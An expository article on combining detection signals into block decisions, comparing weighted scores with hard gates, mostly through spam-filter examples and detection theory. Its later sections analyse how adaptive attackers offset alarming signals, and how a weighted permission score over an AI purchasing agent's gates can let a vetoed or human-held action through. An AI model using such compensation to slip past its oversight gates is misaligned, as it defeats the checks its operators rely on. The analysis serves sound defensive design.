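# Hard gates and weighted scores: combining detection signals when attackers adapt

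## Signals, scores, gates and attackers who adapt

A weighted score and a hard gate are two ways of turning several measurements into one decision to block an input or let it through. Spam filters, malware scanners, identity checks and the safeguards around AI models all make this decision, and most of them have more than one measurement to use. Each measurement is a detection signal, a number that tends to be higher when the input is hostile. A weighted score multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the products and blocks the input if the total reaches a threshold. A hard gate blocks the input if one signal reaches its own threshold, regardless of the other signals.

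Spammers and intruders learn how a detection rule works and change what they send, so choosing between a gate and a score is not purely a statistical problem. An attacker may be able to offset one alarming feature in a score with several innocent-looking ones, or to pass a gate that depends on a single feature by changing that feature.

### One message, four rules

A spam filter might combine three signals, each running from 0 (looks harmless) to 1 (looks hostile). The first is the estimated probability that the text asks for a password or other credentials. The second reflects the sending address's past record, and the third reflects how suspicious the links are. The filter weights them 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks a message when the weighted total reaches 0.60. The weights and threshold come from a software vendor's introductory example, which Zabolotnii (2026) discusses in *Trust Is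 Not a Score* as a typical case of additive scoring. The sender and link signals are invented for illustration.

A phishing message now arrives from a hijacked account. Its text scores 0.85, the account has a clean record (0.10) and the link leads to an obscure but not notorious site (0.40). The total is

0.45 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.51,

which falls short of 0.60, so the weighted score delivers the message. A sole gate, meaning one hard gate and no other signal, gives the opposite answer if it sits on the text signal with a threshold of 0.80. An any-alarm rule puts a gate on each of the three signals and blocks when at least one of them fires. With all three thresholds at 0.80 it blocks the message too. An all-alarm rule blocks only when every signal fires, and here two of the three stay quiet, so the message reaches the inbox.

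Other messages split the rules differently:

| Message | Text, sender, links | Weighted score | Sole gate on text | Any-alarm | All-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing from a hijacked account | 0.85, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.51, delivers | blocks | blocks | delivers |
| Crude phishing | 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.90, blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Spam, moderately suspicious throughout | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, blocks | delivers | delivers | delivers |
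| A bank's genuine password notice | 0.82, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.39, delivers | blocks | blocks | delivers |
| Honest mail from a server that spammers also use | 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.32, delivers | delivers | blocks | delivers |

The third row shows why adding signals up helps, since the measurements are strong evidence together but not individually. The last two rows show the drawback of gates, because a harmless message with one odd feature fails however normal its other features are.

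In the first row, the phishing message gets through because the hijacked account has a clean record. If the sender signal had been 0.40 instead of 0.10, the total would have exceeded 0.60. When a benign-looking value on one signal offsets an alarming value on another, the effect is called compensation. Whether it can happen in a given score depends on how the weights compare with the threshold.

Working filters use the same design. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, tests each message against a list of small rules and adds up the scores of those that apply, according to its administrators' guide, *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The guide gives the example of a spam message that got through. Its subject line contained a run of exclamation marks (0.65 points), its body was in HTML only (0.32), three other HTML features added 0.1 each, and an inconclusive result from the trained word classifier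 added 0.001. The total was 1.3 points after rounding, and that system required 9 to treat a message as spam. Scores can also be negative, so some rules count in a message's favour. A signal that only adds to or subtracts from a total like this, and cannot block on its own, is a soft term.

One system can also use both gates and scores. A plugin for SpamAssassin lets an administrator mark certain rules so that, when one of them matches, SpamAssassin skips the remaining rules and immediately classifies the message as spam or legitimate mail. The developers recommend this for rules that separate spam from legitimate mail almost perfectly.

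From here on, a high signal means hostile activity, and a rule blocks when the score reaches the threshold, so a total of exactly 0.60 blocks in the example. SpamAssassin uses the same threshold rule, as does Postfix's *postscreen*, a mail-server component that adds up weighted hits from block lists. Some detectors measure the reverse, such as how closely a fingerprint matches the one on file, so their readings must be inverted before they fit these formulas.

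### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Psychologists distinguished these two families of rules long before spam filters existed. In research on how people choose among flats or job applicants, a compensatory rule lets a strong attribute make up for a weak one, as a weighted sum does, while a non-compensatory rule does not. Hillel Einhorn's 1970 article on non-compensatory models of decision making is an early landmark. According to Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, Einhorn offered a "conjunctive" model as an alternative to the linear one. The chooser sets a cut-off on several attributes and accepts only an option that meets them all. Einhorn found this strategy more appropriate where false positives had serious consequences.

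When psychologists study choice, a positive decision normally means accepting, so a false positive is a bad applicant hired. The equivalent for a mail filter is a hostile message delivered. Delivering a message only if all three signals stay below their cut-offs is the same as blocking it if any one fires, so the psychologists' conjunctive rule is the any-alarm rule. The all-alarm rule is harder to classify. It uses cut-offs and adds nothing up, which would make it non-compensatory in the textbook sense, yet one signal below its cut-off is enough to offset two that fire.

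Zabolotnii notes that when someone chooses a flat, compensation expresses a preference, because a short commute can be worth a higher rent. But when the attributes are safety conditions, compensation means that meeting one condition excuses the breach of another. His proposed scheme for AI agents also treats missing information differently from a typical score. A mandatory gate with an unknown outcome stops the action, as a failed gate would, whereas SpamAssassin's classifier added almost nothing to the total when it was undecided.

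### Error rates, operating points and rare attacks

Two numbers describe how a rule performs. The detection rate is the share of hostile inputs that it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. For AI models that refuse requests, the false positive rate is usually called the false refusal rate. Lowering the rule's threshold increases both rates, because the rule then blocks more inputs of either kind.

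The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the rule blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything, and a better detector's curve comes closer to a high detection rate with few false positives. A deployed system sits at one point on its curve, called the operating point. SpamAssassin's manual in effect proposes several. It describes the default threshold of 5 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, while internet providers should probably choose 8 or 10. The developers advise against deleting flagged mail automatically, because users will complain, and advise anyone who does so anyway to delete only mail that scores 15 or higher. An any-alarm rule has a threshold for each gate, so its possible operating points form a cloud, and the upper edge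 of that cloud is the rule's fair ROC curve.

How many false positives a system can afford depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, the detection rate is 99% and the false positive rate is 1%. Of a million inputs, 100 are hostile and the rule blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of blocks that hit something hostile is

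99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works the same figures through for a medical test, and remarks that the answer surprises most people, himself included. The mistake is to judge the test by its accuracy and forget the base rate, the frequency of the thing it is looking for.

Raising the detection rate above 99% hardly helps, and even lowering it to 70% only reduces the share of blocks that are correct from about 1% to 0.7%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% makes about half the blocks correct. These effects are weaker where hostile inputs are common. If half of all mail were spam, the original 99% detection rate and 1% false positive rate would make 99 in every 100 blocks correct.

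Axelsson studied intrusion detection, where attacks are rarer still. His example assumes a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which are affected by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. In a later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and similar plants. They suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false, though nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. When a filter blocks messages automatically, there is no operator to stop trusting it, and its false positives instead harm the people waiting for those messages.

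### What attackers know and what they can change

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the detector, and their capability, meaning which features of an input they can alter and by how much. They may know the training data, the list of signals, the type of rule, its weights, and any feedback the detector gives. Three levels of knowledge matter most for comparing gates with scores.

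A fixed attacker knows nothing about the detection rule or does not use what he knows. He sends the same message to everyone and accepts that some copies will be blocked. A test set of old spam or malware represents a fixed attacker, even if the people who wrote the samples were adapting at the time, because the samples no longer change.

A second attacker can only query the detector. He opens an account with the mail provider, sends himself variants and checks which ones arrive. The verdict tells him only whether a change was enough, but if he can also see the score, he learns how much each change contributed. SpamAssassin's message headers can list the total, the required total and every rule that fired, which helps administrators and spammers with test accounts alike. Each query takes a little time, and a long run of near-identical messages may itself expose him.

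The third attacker knows the weights and thresholds, so he can calculate the easiest change that will get a message through and send only that one message. This is plausible because SpamAssassin ships its rules and default scores with the software, and anyone can install a copy. He still doesn't know a site's local adjustments or how its word classifier was trained. Biggio and colleagues recommend assuming as little as realistically possible about what a designer can keep secret.

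Attackers who know how a defence works still can't easily make every change they need to evade it. Rewording a message takes minutes, and misspelling the giveaway words is an old trick, but the message must still persuade someone to type in a password. An attacker has to steal a clean sending account, buy one or build one up over time, and the account loses its value once recipients report it. Changing one signal can also change another. For example, moving a fake login page to a newly registered domain escapes the block lists but may trigger a signal that measures the domain's age. Because a change that evades detection can also weaken the attack, the attack success rate counts only attempts that pass the defence and achieve their aim, which excludes a phishing message that gets through the filter but is too vague for anyone to answer.

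### Comparing rules on equal terms

In the table above, the any-alarm rule stopped the hijacked-account message that the weighted score let through, but it also blocked two harmless messages where the score blocked none. Lowering the score's threshold to 0.50 would have caught the phishing message as well, but it would also block more honest mail, and five examples are too few to measure how much. Any rule can catch more attacks if its threshold is loosened, so a comparison must first set the thresholds so that each rule blocks the same share of harmless inputs, say one in 1,000. Differences in detection rate are informative about the rules themselves only after the thresholds are matched in this way.

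Ordinary testing measures detection on a held-back part of the designers' data. This assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, and Biggio and colleagues argue that an adversary who reacts to the detector breaks that assumption. The adversary's changes leave harmless mail unaltered, so at each threshold the false positive rate stays the same while the detection rate drops, which lowers the ROC curve. However, an attacker who corrupts the detector's training data can shift both rates. The size of the drop depends on the attack, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) insist in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence must be tested against attackers who have adapted to its design.

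The crude phishing message, with signals of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, shows why one shared set of attacks is not enough. To pass the sole gate, the attacker must bring the text signal below 0.80, and using a better account does not help. Passing the all-alarm rule requires bringing only one signal below 0.80, whichever is easiest to lower, while the any-alarm rule requires bringing down all three. To pass the weighted score, the attacker must cut the total by a little over 0.30 points, through any combination of signals. Moving to a hijacked account (0.10) and a less suspicious link (0.40) lowers the total to 0.54 with no change to the text.

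Suppose a tester has collected only reworded messages, which lower the text signal to 0.75 and leave the other signals unchanged. The sole gate delivers these messages, but their weighted score of 0.84 is still high enough to block them, so the tester would think the weighted score is the safer design. A colleague who had collected only messages from hijacked accounts with better links would think the gate is safer.

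## Theory: accuracy and false alarms when the attacker does not adapt

The two testers disagree because each collected a different kind of hostile message. If all hostile messages came from one known, fixed distribution, they could settle the question by calculation. Statisticians have known since 1933 which rule detects the most attacks at a given false positive rate. When the signals are independent, that rule adds up a score from each signal.

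### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The likelihood ratio is p1(x)/p0(x), where x is the full set of readings from one input, p1(x) is how common those readings are among hostile inputs, and p0(x) is how common they are among harmless ones. A ratio of 20 means the readings are 20 times as common among hostile inputs as among harmless ones.

*On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) introduced the Neyman-Pearson lemma. According to the lemma, if a rule blocks an input whenever its likelihood ratio reaches some threshold, no other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher detection rate.

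To prove this, suppose the threshold is 10, and compare the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false positive rate. Inputs that both rules block don't affect the comparison. Since the false positive rates are equal, the harmless inputs that only the likelihood-ratio rule blocks must equal in number those that only the rival blocks, say 0.2% of all harmless inputs each. The readings that only the likelihood-ratio rule blocks all have a ratio of 10 or more, so they cover at least 2% of hostile inputs. The readings that only the rival blocks all have a ratio below 10, so they cover less than 2%. The rival therefore detects fewer attacks.

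The designer sets a limit on false positives and, within it, blocks the inputs that yield the most attacks caught per harmless input blocked. The lemma doesn't determine what that limit should be. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They wrote that mathematics can only show how to control the risks of the two kinds of error.

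### From likelihood ratios to a weighted sum

With three signals, p0 and p1 are distributions over all combinations of three readings, and estimating them directly takes a great deal of data. The problem becomes much easier if the signals are conditionally independent. This means that among harmless inputs a high reading on one signal is no guide to the others, and that the same holds among hostile inputs. The likelihood ratio is then the product of one ratio per signal, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

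log [p1(x) / p0(x)] = log [p1(x₁) / p0(x₁)] + log [p1(x₂) / p0(x₂)] + log [p1(x₃) / p0(x₃)]

Each signal raises the score when its reading is more common among hostile inputs than harmless ones, and lowers it when the reading is less common.

This sum is not quite a weighted score yet, because a signal's contribution need not rise in a straight line with its reading. It does so in one standard case. Suppose signal i follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢ, centred on 0 for harmless inputs and on μᵢ for hostile ones. Its log-likelihood ratio is

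(μᵢ / σᵢ²) xᵢ − μᵢ² / (2σᵢ²).

The second term is a constant, which the designer can move into the threshold. The rest is a weighted score in which signal i has weight μᵢ/σᵢ², so a signal should get more weight the further attacks shift it and the less it fluctuates. If hostile readings are also more spread out than harmless ones, a squared term appears, and an unusually low reading can also be evidence of an attack.

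### Three signals and a 1% false positive rate

Take three independent signals, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let an attack raise the average of each from 0 to 1. All three weights μᵢ/σᵢ² equal 1, so the likelihood-ratio rule simply adds the readings. Setting every rule to a total false positive rate of 1% gives these detection rates:

| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
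| Sole gate on one signal | 2.33 | 9% |
| Any-alarm | 2.71 on each signal | 12% |
| At least two of three alarms | 1.56 on each signal | 20% |
| All-alarm | 0.79 on each signal | 20% |
| Equal-weight sum | 4.03 on the total | 28% |

The sole gate has a threshold of 2.33, which a harmless reading exceeds 1% of the time. A hostile reading averages 1, so it must be 1.33 above average to trigger the gate, which happens 9% of the time. Under the any-alarm rule, each gate can have a false positive rate of only about 0.33%. That raises each threshold to 2.71, and each gate then detects 4.3% of attacks. At least one of the three gates fires on 1 − (1 − 0.043)³ of attacks, or 12%.

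The sum of three independent readings has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so its threshold is 2.33 × 1.73 = 4.03. Attacks have an average total of 3. The sum detects an attack when its total is at least 0.59 standard deviations above that average, which happens 28% of the time. These signals are weak, and none of the rules would satisfy a mail provider. If attacks raised each signal by 2 instead of 1, the sole gate would detect 37% of them, the any-alarm rule 56% and the sum 87%.

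Two examples show why the any-alarm rule does worse than the sum. If hostile and harmless inputs are equally common, an input with readings of 1.5 on all three signals is 20 times as likely to be hostile as harmless. Its total of 4.5 exceeds the sum's threshold, but the any-alarm rule lets it through because no single reading reaches 2.71. Under the same assumption, an input with readings of 2.8, 0 and −1 is only 1.35 times as likely to be hostile as harmless, yet the any-alarm rule blocks it. Blocking harmless inputs with readings like these uses up part of the allowed false positive rate.

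The sum loses its advantage if different attacks raise different signals. Suppose each attack raises just one signal, by 3, and the attacks are split equally among the three signals. The average total is still 3, so the sum still detects 28%, but the any-alarm rule now detects 62%. A gate on one signal would detect 75% of the attacks that raise that signal and 1% of the others, or about 26% overall.

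This is consistent with the lemma, because hostile signals are no longer independent (if one is very high, the other two are probably normal). The likelihood ratio is now an average of three ratios, one for each kind of attack. The largest ratio dominates the average, so the best rule behaves much like an any-alarm rule. Neyman and Pearson illustrated the general difficulty with a diagram of one harmless cluster of points and two alternatives in different directions. The best region for rejecting the harmless explanation in favour of one alternative was not the best for the other.

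### The Chair-Varshney rule for yes-or-no alarms

Detectors often report only whether they have fired. In 1986, Z. Chair and P. K. Varshney derived the best way to combine such reports for a radar-like network in which each sensor sends a yes or a no to a central processor. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) explains that the rule is again a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how reliable each sensor is. Let dᵢ be the detection rate of detector i and aᵢ its false positive rate. An alarm adds log(dᵢ/aᵢ) to the total, and silence adds log((1 − dᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ)), which is negative for any useful detector.

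Three invented detectors show how the weights behave, using natural logarithms:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | An alarm adds | Silence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 4.09 | −0.91 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.79 | −0.31 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 1.50 | −2.08 |

Detector C raises so many false alarms that its alarm is weak evidence of an attack, but it misses only one attack in ten, so its silence is strong evidence that an input is harmless. If A fires alone, the total is 1.71, while if B and C fire without A, it is 2.39. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the sum so that silence adds nothing and each alarm adds the difference between the last two columns. Alarms from A, B and C then add 5.00, 2.10 and 3.58 points, the same form as SpamAssassin's list of rules and scores.

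To minimise the expected cost of errors, the designer blocks an input when the total reaches

log [(share of harmless inputs × cost of a false positive) / (share of hostile inputs × cost of a miss)].

If one input in 10,000 is hostile and both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 9.21. All three alarms add up to only 7.39, so the best policy is to block nothing. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false positive, the threshold drops to 2.30. The rule then blocks when B and C fire together but not when A fires alone. Designers rarely know the base rate or the relative harm of the two errors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) recommends the Neyman-Pearson approach for that reason, because it requires only a limit on false positives.

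A hard gate is a limiting case of this sum. If A's false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, its alarm would add 4.79, and the total with B and C silent would be 2.40. A's alarm would then be enough to block, whatever B and C reported. As a detector's false positive rate approaches zero, the amount its alarm adds grows without limit, until silence from the other detectors cannot offset it. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the formula requires probabilities strictly between zero and one, and that a perfectly reliable report has to be handled as a limit. This supports the SpamAssassin developers' advice to let only near-perfect rules decide alone.

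The any-alarm and all-alarm rules are also special cases. Viswanathan and Varshney write that when all the detectors are equally reliable, the best fusion rule blocks if at least k of the n detectors fire. k is 1 for the any-alarm rule and n for the all-alarm rule. Viswanathan and Varshney also cite a result that both rules are suboptimal when there are many detectors.

Combining bare alarms can still beat the best single detector when there are three or more sensors, as Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*. In the table of detection rates, two alarms out of three reach 20%, against 9% for the sole gate. But the Chair-Varshney rule is optimal only for the information the alarms retain, as Abdelkader and colleagues stress. A reading of 1.57 and a reading of 4 both count as one alarm. The equal-weight sum keeps the difference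 between them, which is why it reaches 28%. Thomopoulos and colleagues recovered most of this kind of loss by letting each sensor send a few extra bits about the quality of its decision.

Choosing the gates' thresholds is harder than weighting their alarms. A designer has to search over every combination rule in which an additional alarm never turns a block into a pass and, for each rule, over all the thresholds together. There are 168 such rules for four detectors and 7,581 for five. Viswanathan and Varshney report that even identical sensors sometimes do best with different thresholds, although giving them all the same one usually performs almost as well.

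### How false positives accumulate

A harmless input passes an any-alarm rule only if it passes every gate. If gate i has a false positive rate of aᵢ and false alarms are independent, the chance of passing all n gates is the product of the (1 − aᵢ), so

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ).

Ten gates that each block 1% of harmless inputs together block 9.6% of them, and fifty block 39%. False refusals accumulate in the same way when developers stack several safeguards around a language model.

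Whether or not the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one gate fires can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, because that sum counts an input more than once if several gates fire on it. This limit, called the union bound, is 10% for the ten gates, close to the exact figure, and 50% for the fifty. A designer who wants a total false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% from ten gates can allow each one 0.01%, and the total will stay within the limit however the alarms are related.

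Alarms usually are related, since an unusual but honest message tends to look odd in several respects. The table shows two gates, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, at two extremes:

| Relation between the alarms | Any-alarm: detection, false positives | All-alarm: detection, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84%, 1.99% | 36%, 0.01% |
| Always on the same inputs | 60%, 1% | 60%, 1% |

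When the alarms overlap completely, both rules perform exactly like a single gate. The any-alarm rule produces half as many false positives, but it no longer benefits from one gate detecting attacks that the other misses. The all-alarm rule detects more attacks, but its false positives rise a hundredfold.

Gates that raise alarms on the same harmless inputs need not raise them on the same hostile ones. An any-alarm rule does best with gates that raise false alarms on the same honest messages but detect different attacks. Two classifiers trained on the same old spam may instead miss the same new attacks and raise false alarms on different honest messages. Georgiou (2015), in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, observes that well-trained classifiers tend to make similar predictions even when they work separately.

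Correlation affects the weighted score too. If each pair of signals in the three-signal example has a correlation of 0.5, for both harmless and hostile inputs, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 1.73 to 2.45. At a 1% false positive rate, the sum then detects 14% of attacks instead of 28%. A designer who wrongly assumed independence would set the threshold at 4.03, and harmless inputs would exceed it 5% of the time instead of the planned 1%.

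*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) gives an exact correction for correlated yes-or-no alarms. It extends the 1986 Chair-Varshney rule with terms for the correlations within every pair, triple and larger group of detectors, and reduces to the original rule when all the correlations are zero. Ten detectors have 1,013 such groups, and the designer must estimate each correlation separately for harmless and hostile inputs. Few data sets contain enough attacks to do this.

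### When another signal makes the rule worse

If the designer knows the true distributions, an extra signal never lowers the detection rate, because the best rule can always give it a weight of zero. If the weights are estimated, an extra signal can lower the detection rate. For example, if we add six signals of pure noise to the three-signal example and give all nine a weight of 1, the sum's detection rate falls to 9%, no better than that of a gate on one good signal. Adding more noise signals makes the sum worse than that gate.

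Moderate errors in the weights matter less. Doubling the weight of one of the three good signals lowers the detection rate from 28% to 24%, whereas getting a sign wrong, so that a signal is subtracted when it should have been added, lowers it to 4%. A sign error can easily happen in practice, for instance when a feature that was typical of spam in the training data has since become typical of newsletters.

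Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, give a measured example of an extra signal doing harm. They study backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that the classifier assigns any picture containing a certain trigger to a class the attacker has chosen. To identify that class, they train a small add-on to the network for each candidate class, then measure how large a change it makes (its energy) and how closely the change lines up with the existing weights (its alignment). The backdoor's class should need only a small, well-aligned change, so they put both measures on a common scale and score each class by alignment minus energy.

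They tested variants of this score on 405 models. Top-1 accuracy is the share of models for which the top-ranked class was the right one:

| Score | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 67.2% |
| Energy alone | 73.3% |
| Spectral term alone | 18.8% |
| Alignment and energy | 86.7% |
| All three, spectral term always included | 73.6% |
| All three, spectral term behind a gate | 86.2% |

The spectral term describes how many directions the change is spread over. Adding it to the score cancelled almost all the benefit of combining the other two signals. It carries some information, since it did better than guessing, which would be right at most 10% of the time on these data sets. But it was too weak for the influence it had on the score.

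The gate in the last row decides when the spectral term may enter the score. It does not block inputs as a hard gate would. Arazzi and Nocera tried 30 settings of its two thresholds and found that accuracy rose as the gate became stricter and was highest when the gate never let the term in. They kept the two-signal score. The experiment ranks classes within models and has no false positive rate, so it supports only the narrow point that a designer should test whether a signal improves the total before adding it.

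Multiplying signals is riskier than adding them if one of them may be badly wrong. Georgiou compares multiplying the probabilities from several classifiers with adding or averaging them. Multiplication follows from probability theory when the classifiers are independent, but one classifier that wrongly reports a probability near zero can make the whole product small, while the same mistake has a limited effect on an average. A sum of log-likelihood ratios has the same weakness as a product because it is the logarithm of one. If a signal wrongly implies that a reading is 10,000 times as common among harmless inputs as among harmful ones, it subtracts 9.2 from the total, more than all three alarms in the Chair-Varshney example could add.

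*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) measured the effect in a related problem, where the system weights data from different contributors when training a model and does not block inputs. The system starts with the score from Krum, an established method that favours training examples whose effect on the model resembles that of their neighbours. It then multiplies this score by ratings of how well verified the data are and how reliable the contributor has been. The main tests used 178 wine samples, with false labels on 30% of the training data.

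When the trust ratings were random, multiplying them in gave an error rate of 21.4%, 85% higher than Krum alone. The ratings began to help when their correlation with the true quality of the data reached about 0.5, and at 0.7 the error rate was 40% lower than Krum's. In a separate comparison of combination methods with random ratings, the product was 79% worse than Krum, while a method that rescaled the signals and added them was only 5% worse. A third method ignored the ratings whenever they disagreed with Krum's score. It matched Krum when the ratings were random but still did no better at a correlation of 0.3, where the additive method improved on Krum by 8%. The data set is small and the ratings are simulated, so the break-even point of 0.5 may not hold for other systems.

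Even correct weights go out of date when harmless traffic changes. Suppose the average of each of the three signals rises by 0.5 among harmless inputs, perhaps because a popular mail program starts formatting messages differently. If the thresholds stay the same, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 7% for the equal-weight sum and to 4% for the any-alarm rule. The sum's rate rises more because the sum adds up small shifts in the same direction, whether they come from an attack or a software update. If only one signal drifts, both rules have a false positive rate of about 2%.

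For biometric systems that compare faces or fingerprints, *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) notes that likelihood-ratio fusion is no longer optimal when the estimated distributions differ from the true ones. For sensor networks, *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best rule, which gives less noisy sensors more weight. That rule depends on the signal's energy, which is unknown before detection, so the paper replaces it with simpler rules.

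### The assumption that hostile inputs stay the same

A designer can correct for drift in harmless traffic by taking new measurements, because harmless traffic is plentiful and the people who produce it have no reason to avoid measurement. Attackers, however, gain from changing their traffic. The lemma treats p1, the distribution of hostile readings, as fixed before anyone chooses a rule.

Suppose attackers in the three-signal example make one signal look normal, so that its average among hostile inputs returns to 0. The false positive rate stays at 1%, but the sum's detection rate falls from 28% to 12%. Retraining on the new attacks would drop the useless signal and raise detection to 18%, until the attackers suppress another signal. In Zahn and colleagues' simulation of contributors who fake their credentials, the correlation between trust ratings and data quality fell to about 0.02, far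 below the break-even point, because attackers had a reason to make the ratings uninformative. Fingerprint forgers similarly weaken likelihood-ratio fusion when they make one trait match.

The lemma still holds after each of these changes, but it applies to a new p1 that the designer learns about only afterwards. Neyman and Pearson acknowledged that when different alternatives have different best regions, choosing a good region takes "some further principle". They had in mind alternatives that arise naturally, not an opponent who studies the region and picks the alternative it covers worst.

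## Theory: how an adaptive attacker uses the soft terms

An attacker who knows the weights can look for the signal that is easiest to lower. In the first phishing example, the clean record of a hijacked account offset a text that plainly asked for a password. Only some weighted scores allow such offsets. When the signals are binary, comparing the threshold with the weights shows exactly whether a score does.

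### When a weighted score equals an any-alarm rule

Suppose each signal is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the threshold and all the weights are positive. Zabolotnii proves that the weighted score then gives the same decisions as the any-alarm rule if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

If the threshold is at or below the smallest weight, the score and the any-alarm rule make the same decision on every input. When no signal fires, the total is 0 and both rules let the input through. When at least one fires, the total is at least that signal's weight, which reaches the threshold, so both rules block. If the threshold is higher than the weight of some signal j, the rules differ on an input that triggers only j. The total is then j's weight, which is below the threshold, so the score lets the input through and the any-alarm rule blocks it.

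The second half of the proof depends on Zabolotnii's stated assumption that some input triggers signal j and no other signal. If two signals with weights of 0.30 each always fired together, a threshold of 0.60 would do no harm, because neither would have to block an input alone.

With the phishing filter's weights of 0.45 for text, 0.30 for sender and 0.25 for link, the threshold can be at most 0.25 if each signal is to block by itself. Above that, the link signal can no longer block alone, above 0.30 the sender signal can't either, and above 0.45 no signal can. At the published threshold of 0.60, blocking requires the text signal and at least one other, because the sender and link signals add up to only 0.55. At 0.25 or below, the weights don't affect any decision, and the filter is equivalent to three hard gates.

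### Scores that grant permission

Some systems count in the other direction, so a high total means an action has passed its checks. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) analyses this form for AI agents that place orders for a company. Separate gates check whether the agent has the authority, the budget allows the order and the data behind it are sound. Each gate i gives a score sᵢ between 0 (a veto) and 1 (satisfied), and the system permits the action if the weighted total reaches a threshold τ.

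If gate j gives a veto, the total is highest when every other gate gives 1. It then equals the sum of the other weights, the leave-one-out sum for gate j. The largest leave-one-out sum leaves out the smallest weight, so it equals W − min wᵢ, where W is the sum of all the weights. Besanson's lemma is that some vetoed action can obtain permission if and only if

τ ≤ W − min wᵢ.

When the inequality holds, an action that fails only the gate with the smallest weight and fully satisfies the rest gets through. Otherwise, even the highest total a vetoed action can reach is below τ.

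Zabolotnii's condition follows from converting the scores to risks. Let mᵢ = 1 − sᵢ be the risk from gate i. The weighted total of the scores is W minus the weighted total of the risks, so the system permits an action when its weighted risk total is at most W − τ. Every veto is safe when this limit is less than the smallest weight, that is, when τ > W − min wᵢ. The two results differ only at exact equality, because this system permits an action at its threshold and the other blocks it.

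An earlier draft of Besanson's paper made the stronger claim that any score that rises with each gate's score and permits at least one action must allow some veto to be overridden. A reviewer refuted this with three gates, each weighted 1, and a threshold of 2.5. An action that satisfies all three gates scores 3 and passes, but an action with one veto scores at most 2 and fails. Besanson replaced the claim with the lemma. Adding up scores does not in itself destroy a veto, so a critic of a weighted score has to check the threshold before objecting.

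The lemma covers only gates that give exactly 0. In Besanson's software, a gate can also hold an action for a human to decide, which scores 0.25. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.2, no veto can fail according to the lemma, but an action that one gate holds and two approve scores 2.25 and goes ahead. Besanson found this problem when checking the lemma on 800 random settings. The results contradicted the lemma in 25 of them, all involving actions held for a human.

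He also ran an exhaustive check of 66 sets of weights at four thresholds. Three gates with five possible responses each give 125 combinations, and 98 of these include at least one gate that blocks or holds. In the worst setting, the score permitted 48 of the 98. This figure should be interpreted with care, because putting all the weight on one gate, with a threshold of 0.5, is enough to produce it. Such a score leaves out the other two gates entirely, which is a cruder fault than letting good marks offset bad ones.

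### Negative weights

Neither result allows for negative weights, but SpamAssassin has rules that count in a message's favour. With such rules, a positive signal j keeps its veto only if

wⱼ + (lowest total the other signals can reach) ≥ threshold.

For signals that are on or off, the lowest total is the sum of the other signals' negative weights. An attacker reaches it by triggering every rule that subtracts points and none of the other rules that add points.

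Suppose a filter blocks at 5 points and gives 6 points for a link to a known phishing site. If all other rules add points, the link alone is enough to block a message. If the filter also subtracts 1 point for a valid sender signature and 2 for a domain with a good reputation, the total can fall to 3, and the spammer needs only such a domain to get the link delivered. The designer can raise the link's weight to 8 or reduce the two deductions. A SpamAssassin rule that ends the evaluation as soon as it matches also solves the problem, since the filter never applies the deductions.

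A rule can have negative terms that don't appear in its list of weights. In the Chair-Varshney example, silence from B and C kept A's alarm from triggering a block on its own. Rewriting that rule as points removes the negative terms from the list but raises the threshold from 2.30 to 5.60, so the 5.00 points for A's alarm are still not enough to block.

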